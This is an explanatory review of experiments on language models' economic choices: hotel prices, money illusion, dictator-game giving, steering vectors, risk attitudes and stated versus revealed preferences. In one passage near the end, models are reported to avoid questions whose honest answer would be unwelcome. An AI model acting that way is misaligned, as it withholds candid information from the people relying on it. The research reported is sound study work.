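All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and all of them were pricing someone else's discomfort. The prompt didn't include the user's income or how much they minded waiting, so a model had to guess what the user would want.

### Paying for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred prices from choices instead of asking about one offer at a time. Models acting as travel assistants made 240 choices between pairs of hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in price and in six features, such as the view and whether the guest could cancel. The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each feature a weight b and each dollar of price a weight −c. The implied willingness to pay for a feature is b/c, the price increase that would cancel out its appeal.

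The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars, each worth about 13 US cents, beside those from a 2015 study of people.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
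| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued the club and free cancellation more. A model's prices can differ from the human figures without being wrong, because travellers differ and a model choosing for a stranger may have good reason to keep a booking refundable. The formula explained Gemini's choices best and Llama's worst. Several smaller models were so inconsistent that the researchers did not report prices for them, and some of these always picked whichever room came first.

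Swapping the order of the two rooms changed GPT-4o's price for the view from 116 to 365, Llama's from 511 to 193, and Gemini's only from 264 to 241. Gemini's prices also changed least when Reusens and colleagues rephrased the prompt, whereas some of Llama's became negative. Quoting room prices in US dollars made little difference overall.

All three models valued things more when the descriptions were longer. Cutting the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value they placed on the club. Adding a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled Gemini's price for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices. Some change is reasonable because cocktails and sunsets are real attractions, but a hotel could exploit the effect by writing longer descriptions.

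The largest changes came from information about the guest. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied price for the club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 (about US$12,000). The formula divides by the weight on price, so its result becomes enormous when price hardly matters, and the figure doesn't mean that Gemini thought breakfast and cocktails were worth that much. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. In both cases it followed the user's stated priorities, as an assistant should.

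### When a dollar buys less

Prices can also mislead when the value of money changes. Money illusion is the mistake of judging a sum by its face value (nominal value) instead of by what it can buy (real value). In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from a 1997 study of people. They asked each model every question ten times and pooled the 60 answers to each question. The effect appears reliable in people, since the *Money Illusion* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications lists a successful replication from 2021.

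In one question, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation and Barbara gets 5% in a year with 4% inflation. Ann is better off in real terms, and 98% of the models' answers and 71% of people's were correct about this. But only 47% of the models' answers and 36% of people's named Ann as happier. For the models, this need not be an error, because the question asks how people feel, and a model may be predicting that Barbara will enjoy the larger raise more even though it buys her less.

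Two other questions ask the model to make a decision itself. In the scenario, all prices and incomes have risen by 25%, including the prices of an armchair it had planned to buy and a desk it had planned to sell. In about two-thirds of the answers, the model correctly kept its plans. Most of the others showed money illusion, with the model less willing to buy and more willing to sell. Because the results are pooled, it isn't clear whether every model was sometimes wrong or a few models were wrong nearly every time.

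The models were also inconsistent in how they treated past purchase prices. When asked what it costs to drink a bottle of wine that they bought for $20 and could now sell for $75, they answered $75 in 97% of cases, compared with 20% for people. In another question, two booksellers have just sold copies of the same book. Tom bought his for $20 and sold it for $44, while Joe bought his a year later, after 10% inflation, for $22 and sold it for $45. Joe got the higher price for the same book, but the models answered 77% of the time that Tom had made the better deal, apparently because his profit was a dollar larger. In some survey answers, the models named money illusion or cited the 1997 study, so they may have done well on certain questions by recognising them.

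### Is there one exchange rate?

A model with a single exchange rate between money and other goods could still put a higher price on a rich user's time than on a poor user's, or pay more when an employer covers the bill. But its prices should not depend on the language of the prompt or on which hotel room is listed first. By that standard, most of the models in these studies don't have a single exchange rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest, with fairly steady prices for most hotel features when nothing relevant changes. But it was only choosing rooms for other people, and none of these experiments tested whether it would value a view the same if it were selling the room.

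## Dividing money when the other side has no say

In the ultimatum game, a player who offers half may be generous, or may only fear that the other player will refuse a low offer and leave both with nothing. The dictator game removes that fear, because one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. A dictator who cares only about their own money gives nothing.

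Most people give the other side something. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) cites a review in which human dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) says that gifts tend to cluster at nothing and at half, and that small changes to the experiment can change the results. For example, in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, people's offers to robots differed significantly between real and hypothetical money, as offers to other people had in earlier work. So the 28% is only a rough benchmark for a model that divides imaginary dollars.

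### Why a fair-minded player gives half

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up money to make shares more equal. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula for it in 1999. If player i ends up with x_i and player j with x_j, the outcome is worth this much to player i:

x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The number α measures how much the player minds having less than the other person, and β how much the player minds having more. Each penalty applies only when there is a gap in that direction.

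Suppose a dictator has $100 and the other player has nothing. Giving away $1 costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap by $2, from $100 to $98, so it changes the value of the outcome by 2β − 1. With β = 0.3, each dollar given makes the outcome worse by 40 cents, so the dictator keeps everything. With β = 0.6, each dollar given improves it by 20 cents, so the dictator gives until the shares are equal. A dictator who dislikes inequality never gives more than half, because giving more would lose money and also put the other player ahead.

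The formula thus predicts that a player gives nothing when β is below 0.5 and half when it is above. This matches the two clusters in human giving, but not the gifts in between. An even split also can't show how far β is above 0.5, because a player with β = 0.6 and a player with β = 2 both give exactly half.

### Estimates for nine models

Cook and colleagues first checked eight of their ten open models with a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot into two shares and the other picks first. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally, and the models did, but a model that answers "half" to every question would also pass.

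In the dictator game, only Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick consistently offered close to nothing. Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers. They swap the usual labels and report logarithms, so the table converts their estimates to ordinary numbers and uses the labels above. The table omits Gemma 3 because it always offered nothing, which left no variation to fit.

| | β (dislike of having more) | α (dislike of having less) |
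|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The human figures come from a review of earlier experiments. If that review used the usual labels, the two human numbers should be swapped, but both are below 0.5 either way. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model here except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are.

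Taken literally, the estimates are hard to believe. A player who is ahead narrows the gap by $1 for every $1 they throw away, so a player with β above 1 would rather destroy their own money than have more than someone else. Eight of the nine models have an estimated β above 1, but the experiment never gave them the option to destroy money.

The offers can't establish the size of β anyway, because the fitted formula includes a third number for random variation between runs, and weaker preferences with less randomness predict the same offers as stronger preferences with more. For Mistral Small 3.2, setting α to 0, β to 0.90 and the randomness to less than a quarter of its estimated value gives exactly the same predictions as the published numbers. The data support a β above 0.5 for most of the models and average offers well above the human 28%, but they don't show that the models' aversion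 to inequality is several times as strong as people's.

### Disguising the game

Cook and colleagues then kept the payoffs and changed the story, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a landlord decides how much to cut a tenant's rent, and will receive the full rent even if the tenant rejects the offer and leaves. In another, a traveller back from Japan can exchange some yen at full value or sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. In every version, a purely selfish player would offer zero. The table shows the estimated offers when the prompt didn't ask for a reason.

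| Model | Dictator game, model as player | Landlord's rent cut | Discount on yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 23% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Masking mostly moved offers towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. But Gemma 3 became more generous as a landlord, and Phi 4 still advised the traveller to sell the yen for less than half their value. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend did not significantly change any model's discount, which is odd if the discount reflects concern for the other person.

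Cook and colleagues infer from the models' written reasoning that masking works partly by leading the models away from knowledge of economic games. But the stories also change who has a claim to the money. The pot in a dictator game is a windfall, while the landlord is owed the rent and the traveller owns the yen. People treat these cases differently too. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) note in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that a dictator who had to work for the money may see the other player as less deserving. A fair-minded person could split a found $100 and still not halve a tenant's rent, so the lower offers in the stories don't prove that the models split the dictator-game pot evenly because they recognised the game.

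Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested the same problem more systematically. They wrote many descriptions of seven economic tasks, including the dictator game, varying the framing and style but not the payoffs. They fitted a simple rule to a model's choices under some descriptions and used it to predict the model's choices under another. The rule often predicted worse than one fitted directly to the new description. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped on average, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others.

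Even trivial changes to a prompt can alter how much a model gives away. Einwiller and colleagues gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions). Most answers centred on an even split, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 rarely moved far from it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference, but the long one that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini noticeably more generous.

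When these models didn't split the money evenly, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away most of it. Inequity aversion can't explain this, because giving more than half costs the dictator money and makes the shares less equal. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) also reports offers above half in the ultimatum game. This generosity may come from an assistant's habit of putting the other party first. Some of it could also be error, because each model wrote a free-text answer and then extracted the numbers from its own reply.

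### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also change the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts about a currency trader that differed only in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". The difference in a model's internal activity between the two prompts is a control vector, which they added to or subtracted from the activity while the model played the dictator game. Offers moved towards zero when they pushed the activity in the "rational" direction and towards half when they pushed it in the "fair" direction. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split.

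The vector came from prompts about currency trading but also changed offers in the dictator game, so these models seem to represent a contrast between fairness and self-interest that applies in more than one scenario. The same model can make fair or self-interested offers, and its default offer shows only what it does without steering.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller components of this contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model divide $100 as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker", keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The model gave away 49.1% as the generous character, 22.1% as the selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither adjective.

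Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. They looked for features that differed in the same direction between the generous and selfish prompts across nine pairs, which used different sums of money and synonyms. They kept the 2,048 strongest features, about 0.024% of the total.

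They then sorted these features by the kind of task that activated them. One group of 328 was relatively more active on problems with several steps, such as school mathematics, and another group of 327 on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive.

In the main test, the model read the generous prompt while the researchers replaced the values of the 328 reasoning features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two characters. Swapping the quick-judgement features lowered giving by only 1.0 point, and swapping a random set of the same size from the unsorted features lowered it by 0.6 points. The reverse swaps, under the selfish prompt, raised giving in a similar pattern.

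Zhang and colleagues also combined the features from both groups into a single direction and applied it under the neutral prompt. This moved the model towards an even split or towards giving nothing, depending on which way they pushed. The same direction had similar effects in other games. In the trust game, a player sends money that triples on the way, and the recipient may return some of it. The model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness.

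This is good evidence that the features help cause the offers, but weaker evidence that they represent altruism. Zhang and colleagues labelled each feature by the words it makes the model more likely to write. Their list for fairness includes "half", "middle" and "50", and their list for self-interest includes "zero", "low" and "small". One of their example fairness features mainly promotes "intermediate" and "middle". So applying the direction may partly just shift the model from small numbers to middling ones, which would also fit the change in the trust game. As a check, the researchers applied the direction to three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so this doesn't rule out that the direction moves answers towards the middle when any number is allowed.

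Features linked to emotional words had little effect on Llama's offers. Tak and colleagues also tested the dictator game with pots of $5 to $15 and found that inducing sadness made models in thinking mode give more, as it tends to do with people. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that answered without reasoning first. Emotion may have had little effect on Llama because the prompt asked only for a number.

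### Other reasons to offer half

A model that offers half because it recognises a famous game is more likely to be recalling the ultimatum game, where larger offers are common, than the dictator game. Phi 4 seems to have made this mistake in the earlier example. A model that correctly recognised the dictator game should recall average gifts of about 28%, or the textbook answer of zero for a selfish player.

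Some models also showed signs of confusion when the prompt made them advisers to the player and told them that the player's objective was to get as many points as possible. Both Mistral Small models and both Llama 4 models advised offering 6% or less, but Phi 4 advised offering 52% and OLMo 2 advised 53%. These large offers could come from a preference for fairness strong enough to override the client's stated goal, or from a mistaken belief that a refusal would leave the client with nothing.

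One way to test whether a model is recalling a famous result or responding to incentives is to change the payoffs so that the result no longer makes sense. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with several other games. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) did something similar with the dictator game by changing how much a gift was worth to the recipient. This also tests whether a model simply picks the round number in the middle.

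If the dictator has $100 and every dollar given becomes $4 for the other player, giving $20 leaves both players with $80. If every dollar given becomes only 25 cents, equal shares require giving $80, which leaves both with $20. A strongly inequity-averse player therefore gives less when each dollar given is worth more to the other player. An altruist tends to give more, because the other player gains more from each dollar. A model that picks the middle option gives $50 in both cases.

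GPT-3.5 behaved as if it were picking the middle. GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than inequity aversion. Cook and colleagues used only the ordinary game, where the recipient gets exactly what the giver gives up. All three motives can lead to an even split in that game, so they assumed inequity aversion in their estimates rather than testing it against the alternatives. The results for the two OpenAI models don't support that assumption.

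Other models' answers may also be biased towards the middle. Cook and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1, which makes 0.5 an easy answer for a model that misunderstands the question. Phi 4's 53% discount on the yen looks like an example. But the middle can't be every model's default, since Mistral Small 3.2 offered 51% when the prompt cast it as "Player A" but advised offering only 6% when it was helping that player.

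An assistant may also divide money equally because that looks fair. Llama's default gift of 46.4% was only 2.7 points below its gift as a "generous" character, but 24.3 points above its gift as a "selfish" one. Training on human ratings could encourage even splits if raters approve of them. Cook and colleagues also report that offers generally fell as the stories implied more anonymity, as one would expect from a player who gives in order to be seen as fair.

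But those stories also changed the subject and the ownership of the money, so anonymity may not be the cause. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick are also trained assistants, yet they kept nearly everything. A cleaner test would vary only whether anyone will learn how the model divided the money in the dictator game. If concern for the other player's share explains the giving, the amount should be the same either way.

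### How generous people think a model should be

People's expectations of a model determine whether it must split money evenly to look fair. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half judged a human dictator, and the other half judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Ratings ran from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

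People rated an even split the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model, so they don't expect a model to be more generous than a human. However, nearly twice as many gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model did it. They judged the model more harshly in eight of the eleven cases. For example, giving £4 and keeping £6 scored 0.21 points lower when a model did it. The difference was generally larger for selfish splits than for generous ones, but the equal split also scored 0.20 points lower, so some of the disapproval seems to be about letting a model decide at all.

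These ratings suggest that a developer who wants the public to approve of a model has a reason to train it to split money equally. But the participants were judging how someone else's £10 was split, and someone whose own money was at stake might want the model to keep more.

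## Whether the choices add up to one stable valuation

Suppose a model prefers a concert ticket to a train ticket, a train ticket to a book voucher, and a book voucher to a concert ticket. If it has the concert ticket and will pay $1 for each swap it prefers, a trader can give it the voucher, then the train ticket, then the concert ticket again, leaving it with the same ticket and $3 less. Economists call this a money pump. No fixed set of values would produce these choices, so we can't infer from them what the model values.

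Revealed preference requires that the chooser can compare any two options (completeness) and prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C (transitivity). If both conditions hold for a finite list of options, we can give each option a number, called its utility, such that the chooser always picks the option with the higher number. A single choice, such as refusing a coin toss or splitting $100 evenly, can't violate these conditions because some set of utilities always fits it. Testing the conditions therefore requires comparing many choices.

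### From scores to utilities

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers need a version of utility that allows for chance. When a model picks its next token, it first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If u_A is the score for the answer "A", the probability of "A" is

P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) / Σ exp(u_j/τ),

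where the sum runs over all tokens. The number τ, called the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. If "A" and "B" are the only answers that matter, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)).

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more predictable but doesn't change which option has the higher score.

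In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster show that this rule has exactly the form of a random-utility model, which economists have used since the 1970s to describe human choices. In that model, the chooser adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the highest total:

U_i = u_i + τε_i.

The disturbances ε_i are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that ε is below z is exp(−exp(−z)).

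The proof is short for two options. Let t = exp(−ε) for each option. The chance that t is greater than some number s is then exp(−s). Option A wins if ε_B is less than ε_A + (u_A − u_B)/τ, which is the same as t_B being greater than c·t_A, with c = exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ). For a given t_A, the chance of this is exp(−c·t_A). Averaging over all values of t_A gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−t)·exp(−ct) dt = 1/(1 + c),

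which is the model's own formula. With a score gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, c is 0.37 and the result is again 73%.

Economists have to estimate people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly.

However, the result is weaker than it sounds, because any single menu fits it. A model that picks the first option 73% of the time has a score gap of 1 in favour of that option, even if the two options are identical. The gap can be called a utility, but it doesn't show that the model values the first option more. Buchanan and Foster accept this and treat the consistency conditions as something to test. If scores measure how much a model values the options, they should carry over from one menu to another. For example, if X beats Y by 1 and Y beats Z by 0.5, then X should beat Z by 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the model should then choose X over Z 82% of the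 time, whichever is listed first.

### The same portfolios in different menus

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each question described two investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The standard deviation represents risk because it measures how far the return tends to stray from its average. The model had to reply with one letter. The researchers read the scores that seven open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, gave each letter, and relied mainly on repeated answers from five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also swapped the order of the portfolios and averaged the results to cancel out any tendency to pick the first or second option.

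They then gave each model a score from 0 to 1 on six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Dominance | It prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference on the way to preferring it | 1.00 for all |
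| Transitivity | Its preferences don't go in circles | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | It gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third, worse portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models did well whenever return and risk determined the answer, but badly when something irrelevant changed. When two portfolios were identical, Gemma 4 put almost all the probability on one answer letter. This is harmless in itself, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

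Adding a worse third option matters more. The score for this effect is 2/(1 + m), where m is the factor by which the odds between the first two portfolios change. Gemma 4 scores 0.12, which means the odds change fifteenfold, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.92, a change of about 17%. The model usually still ranks the two portfolios in the same order, but the size of its preference depends on which other options are offered.

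This score is also lower for models with strong preferences, because their score gaps are larger to begin with. Buchanan and Foster later trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but preferences of different strengths. Making the preferences four times as strong lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.50. Llama's original score of 0.92 may therefore be partly due to its weak preferences between portfolios.

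The near-perfect results also have limits. The transitivity test checks only which option wins each comparison, so it can't show whether the gaps between X, Y and Z add up as they should. The tests of dominance, continuity and transitivity also average over both orders of the options, whereas a model in use usually sees only one. In a separate count for the seven open models, the order never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios that the fitted formula valued equally. Someone selling investments could therefore sway many close decisions by listing a favoured product in the right place.

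### How much risk each model accepts

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula that values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

If β is 0, only the average return matters, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

This range is wide enough to change decisions. A portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% is worth 5 − 875β more than one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, so it is the better choice if β is below 0.0057. The fitted values imply that GPT-4o mini (0.004) would take the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o (0.007) the safer one. Some of these preferences are weak. For the same pair, the fitted formula gives Llama 3.1 8B only a 53% chance of picking the safer portfolio, while Gemma 4 has an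 84% chance of picking the riskier one.

The wording of the question also affects β. Putting the same figures in a compact layout reduced Llama's β from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost no dislike of risk. Ministral's β, the highest of the twelve at 0.0114, fell to 0.0043, about the same as Gemma 4's, which stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Gemma 4 therefore had one of the steadiest attitudes to risk, even though its odds changed most when a third option appeared. Llama had the least steady attitude to risk, although its odds changed least.

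Reasoning before answering lowered β in two of four small open models and raised it in the other two. It strengthened the effect of the options' order in all four.

### Training a risk attitude into a model

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular risk attitude. They picked a target β and used the formula to calculate the score gap that a chooser with this β would have in each of thousands of menus. They then adjusted the model's weights to bring its score gaps closer to those targets.

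Training brought each copy's β close to its target. On new menus, a copy trained towards a β of 0.0001 had a β of 0.000087, and a copy trained towards 0.0045 had a β of 0.00456. The second copy took less than an hour to train.

The copies had to be trained for consistency as well as for the target β. An earlier version of the method, which aimed mainly at the right score gaps, also hit both targets, but its copies scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the test with a worse third option. After the researchers added penalties for inconsistent answers, the scores were 0.95 and 0.80. So a model can have the intended β on average and still change its odds when an irrelevant option appears.

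Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an hour of it might replace a deep risk attitude as quickly as a shallow one. Whether the change spreads to other kinds of choices would be a better sign of depth than how quickly it happens. If the nearly risk-neutral copy also became more willing to accept the $15-or-$10 coin toss, or to turn down an extended warranty, training would have changed something general. Otherwise, the copy may only have learned a formula for portfolios. Buchanan and Foster tested their copies only on portfolio menus.

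Training may not have had much to replace in Llama. Changing the layout of the question had already lowered the model's β to 0.00015, nearly as low as training did, so the attitude that training replaced seems to have depended on one way of asking the question.

### From one task to another

A stable valuation should also show up in more than one kind of task. In an early attempt to check this, *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, on the ultimatum game, gambles, and choices between $1,000 later and a smaller sum now.

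The researchers first checked whether each model understood each task well enough for its answers to be meaningful. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed on all three tasks. Four of the other models sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. Most of the remaining gambling failures came from models that rejected a sure amount and then accepted a worse one.

The two models that passed judged the probabilities of gains more accurately than people do, but they discounted delayed money more steeply. When they faced losses, GPT-4 avoided risk and GPT-4 Turbo sought it. Ross and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were neither entirely human-like nor entirely rational, and that most struggled to behave consistently across settings.

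Newer models make fewer basic errors, but some of the mismatch between tasks remains. GPT-4o mini was risk-averse in the portfolio task, but in Marks and Vollberg's experiment it took more than half of the gambles that were worse on average than the sure amount. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the highest β values in the portfolio task, yet it often went bankrupt on the simulated slot machine when it could change its stake between rounds. Different stakes and missing odds could explain part of the inconsistency, but a single weight on risk is unlikely to produce both kinds of behaviour.

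### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a valuation that covers much more than money. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked in both orders and fitted a random-utility model to the answers. In this version the disturbances follow a normal distribution, and each outcome x has both an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x:

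P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If the average utilities differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, and 76% of the time when both are 1. The spread therefore measures how erratically a model values an outcome.

More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce 25%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and aren't simply repeating opinions from their training.

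The low rate of circles rules out random answers but not imitation. A model could produce very few circles by answering every question the way a typical person would, and a model that imitated people more accurately would probably produce even fewer. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, so the fitted utilities don't show how much the order affects an individual answer.

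Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They assumed that the utility of a good rises with the logarithm of its amount, then found the amounts of two goods that had equal utility. In one widely discussed result, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Exchange rates of this kind are much more sensitive than rankings to small changes in utility. For example, if $N has a utility of 0.5 × ln N, an outcome with a utility of 3 is worth about $400, and one with a utility of 3.5 is worth about $1,100. A change of that size could barely affect the ranking, yet it almost triples the price.

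Critics also questioned how the models interpreted being asked which "state of the world" they would prefer. If the options are receiving $30 and a stranger being saved from a terminal illness, a model might pick the money because it is the more surprising good news, without accounting for the stranger's death. One critic reran the published code with options that spelled out both consequences. Money then lost value relative to lives, and the preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

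The researchers answered that other rewordings had given similar results and that a model's utilities stayed stable during long programming tasks, although assigning it a different persona changed them. They also reported that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one, so the original rates may describe a model's quick answers better than the answers it gives after reasoning.

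The study's results on delayed money have a different problem. A hyperbolic curve, which Ross and colleagues also used, described the models' choices well. On this curve, a sum x that arrives after d months is worth

x/(1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. A close fit may look like evidence of a stable valuation, but a hyperbolic chooser can change its mind simply because time passes. With k = 0.1, $130 in four months is worth $93 now, so the chooser takes $100 today instead. If both payments are a year further away, the $100 is worth $45 and the $130 is worth $50, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it will abandon that plan and take the $100. Someone who discounted money by the same percentage every month would never reverse a choice in this way.

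### Saying, choosing and doing

So far, all these choices have been answers to questions. Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and the two often differ. Models show a hint of the same gap, since their ratings of how they would feel about losing money did little to explain their gambles.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that models endorse with their choices in specific scenarios. For risk, it uses six general questions, each worded eleven ways, and 39 scenarios. In one scenario, the model chooses between a certain $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. A second version adds that most players have recently chosen the gamble.

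The researchers measure deviation as the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often its choices follow it. For example, a model that endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings but follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios has a deviation of 0.32. For the risk questions, the average deviation was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1.00, a complete reversal. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

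These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. The $50 and the gamble are worth the same on average, so a risk-neutral model can choose either, and can follow the other players without contradicting itself. A model can also dislike risk in general and still accept a gamble if the terms are good enough. The scenarios also don't really reveal preferences in the economists' sense, because the model never receives the $50.

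That last criticism comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, 20 models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

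For tasks with the same length of output, the models generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. The models might instead be avoiding errors, since a mistake is more likely in a long list of conversions than in a long list of metaphors, which have no single correct answer.

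The models also chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective writing they produce when free to choose a topic. They tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, although this trend was weaker without the models that strongly tended to pick the question in one position.

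In a third experiment, on professional work, the models tended to avoid tasks from finance and insurance, real estate, and retail. This is a preference about the kind of work, so it doesn't show that they dislike money or value it less.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model that chooses to sort 160 words then has to sort them. In the money experiments, a model writes only a single letter, whether it chooses $50 or the gamble. The word-sorting experiment's results suggest that models can have fairly stable preferences when a choice determines what they do next. The results don't show that money is part of those preferences, because none of the options involved payment.

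Researchers could test that by giving a model a budget it can spend to skip tedious word sorting, and then offering it gambles with the same budget. Losing $10 would then mean sorting more words. If the model's choices between gambles matched the prices it paid to avoid the work, money would have a consistent instrumental value for it, at least within that task.

A preference may still be too weak to serve as an incentive. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect.

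## Whether the valuation belongs to the model or to the character it plays

In most of these experiments, the model answered as its default Assistant. According to the persona account, post-training only made that character the default, and the same model could still play a miser or a gambler, each with its own λ and idea of a fair share. Marks and colleagues credit this account to earlier writers, including janus, in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, and Shanahan and colleagues, who wrote about role play in language models in 2023.

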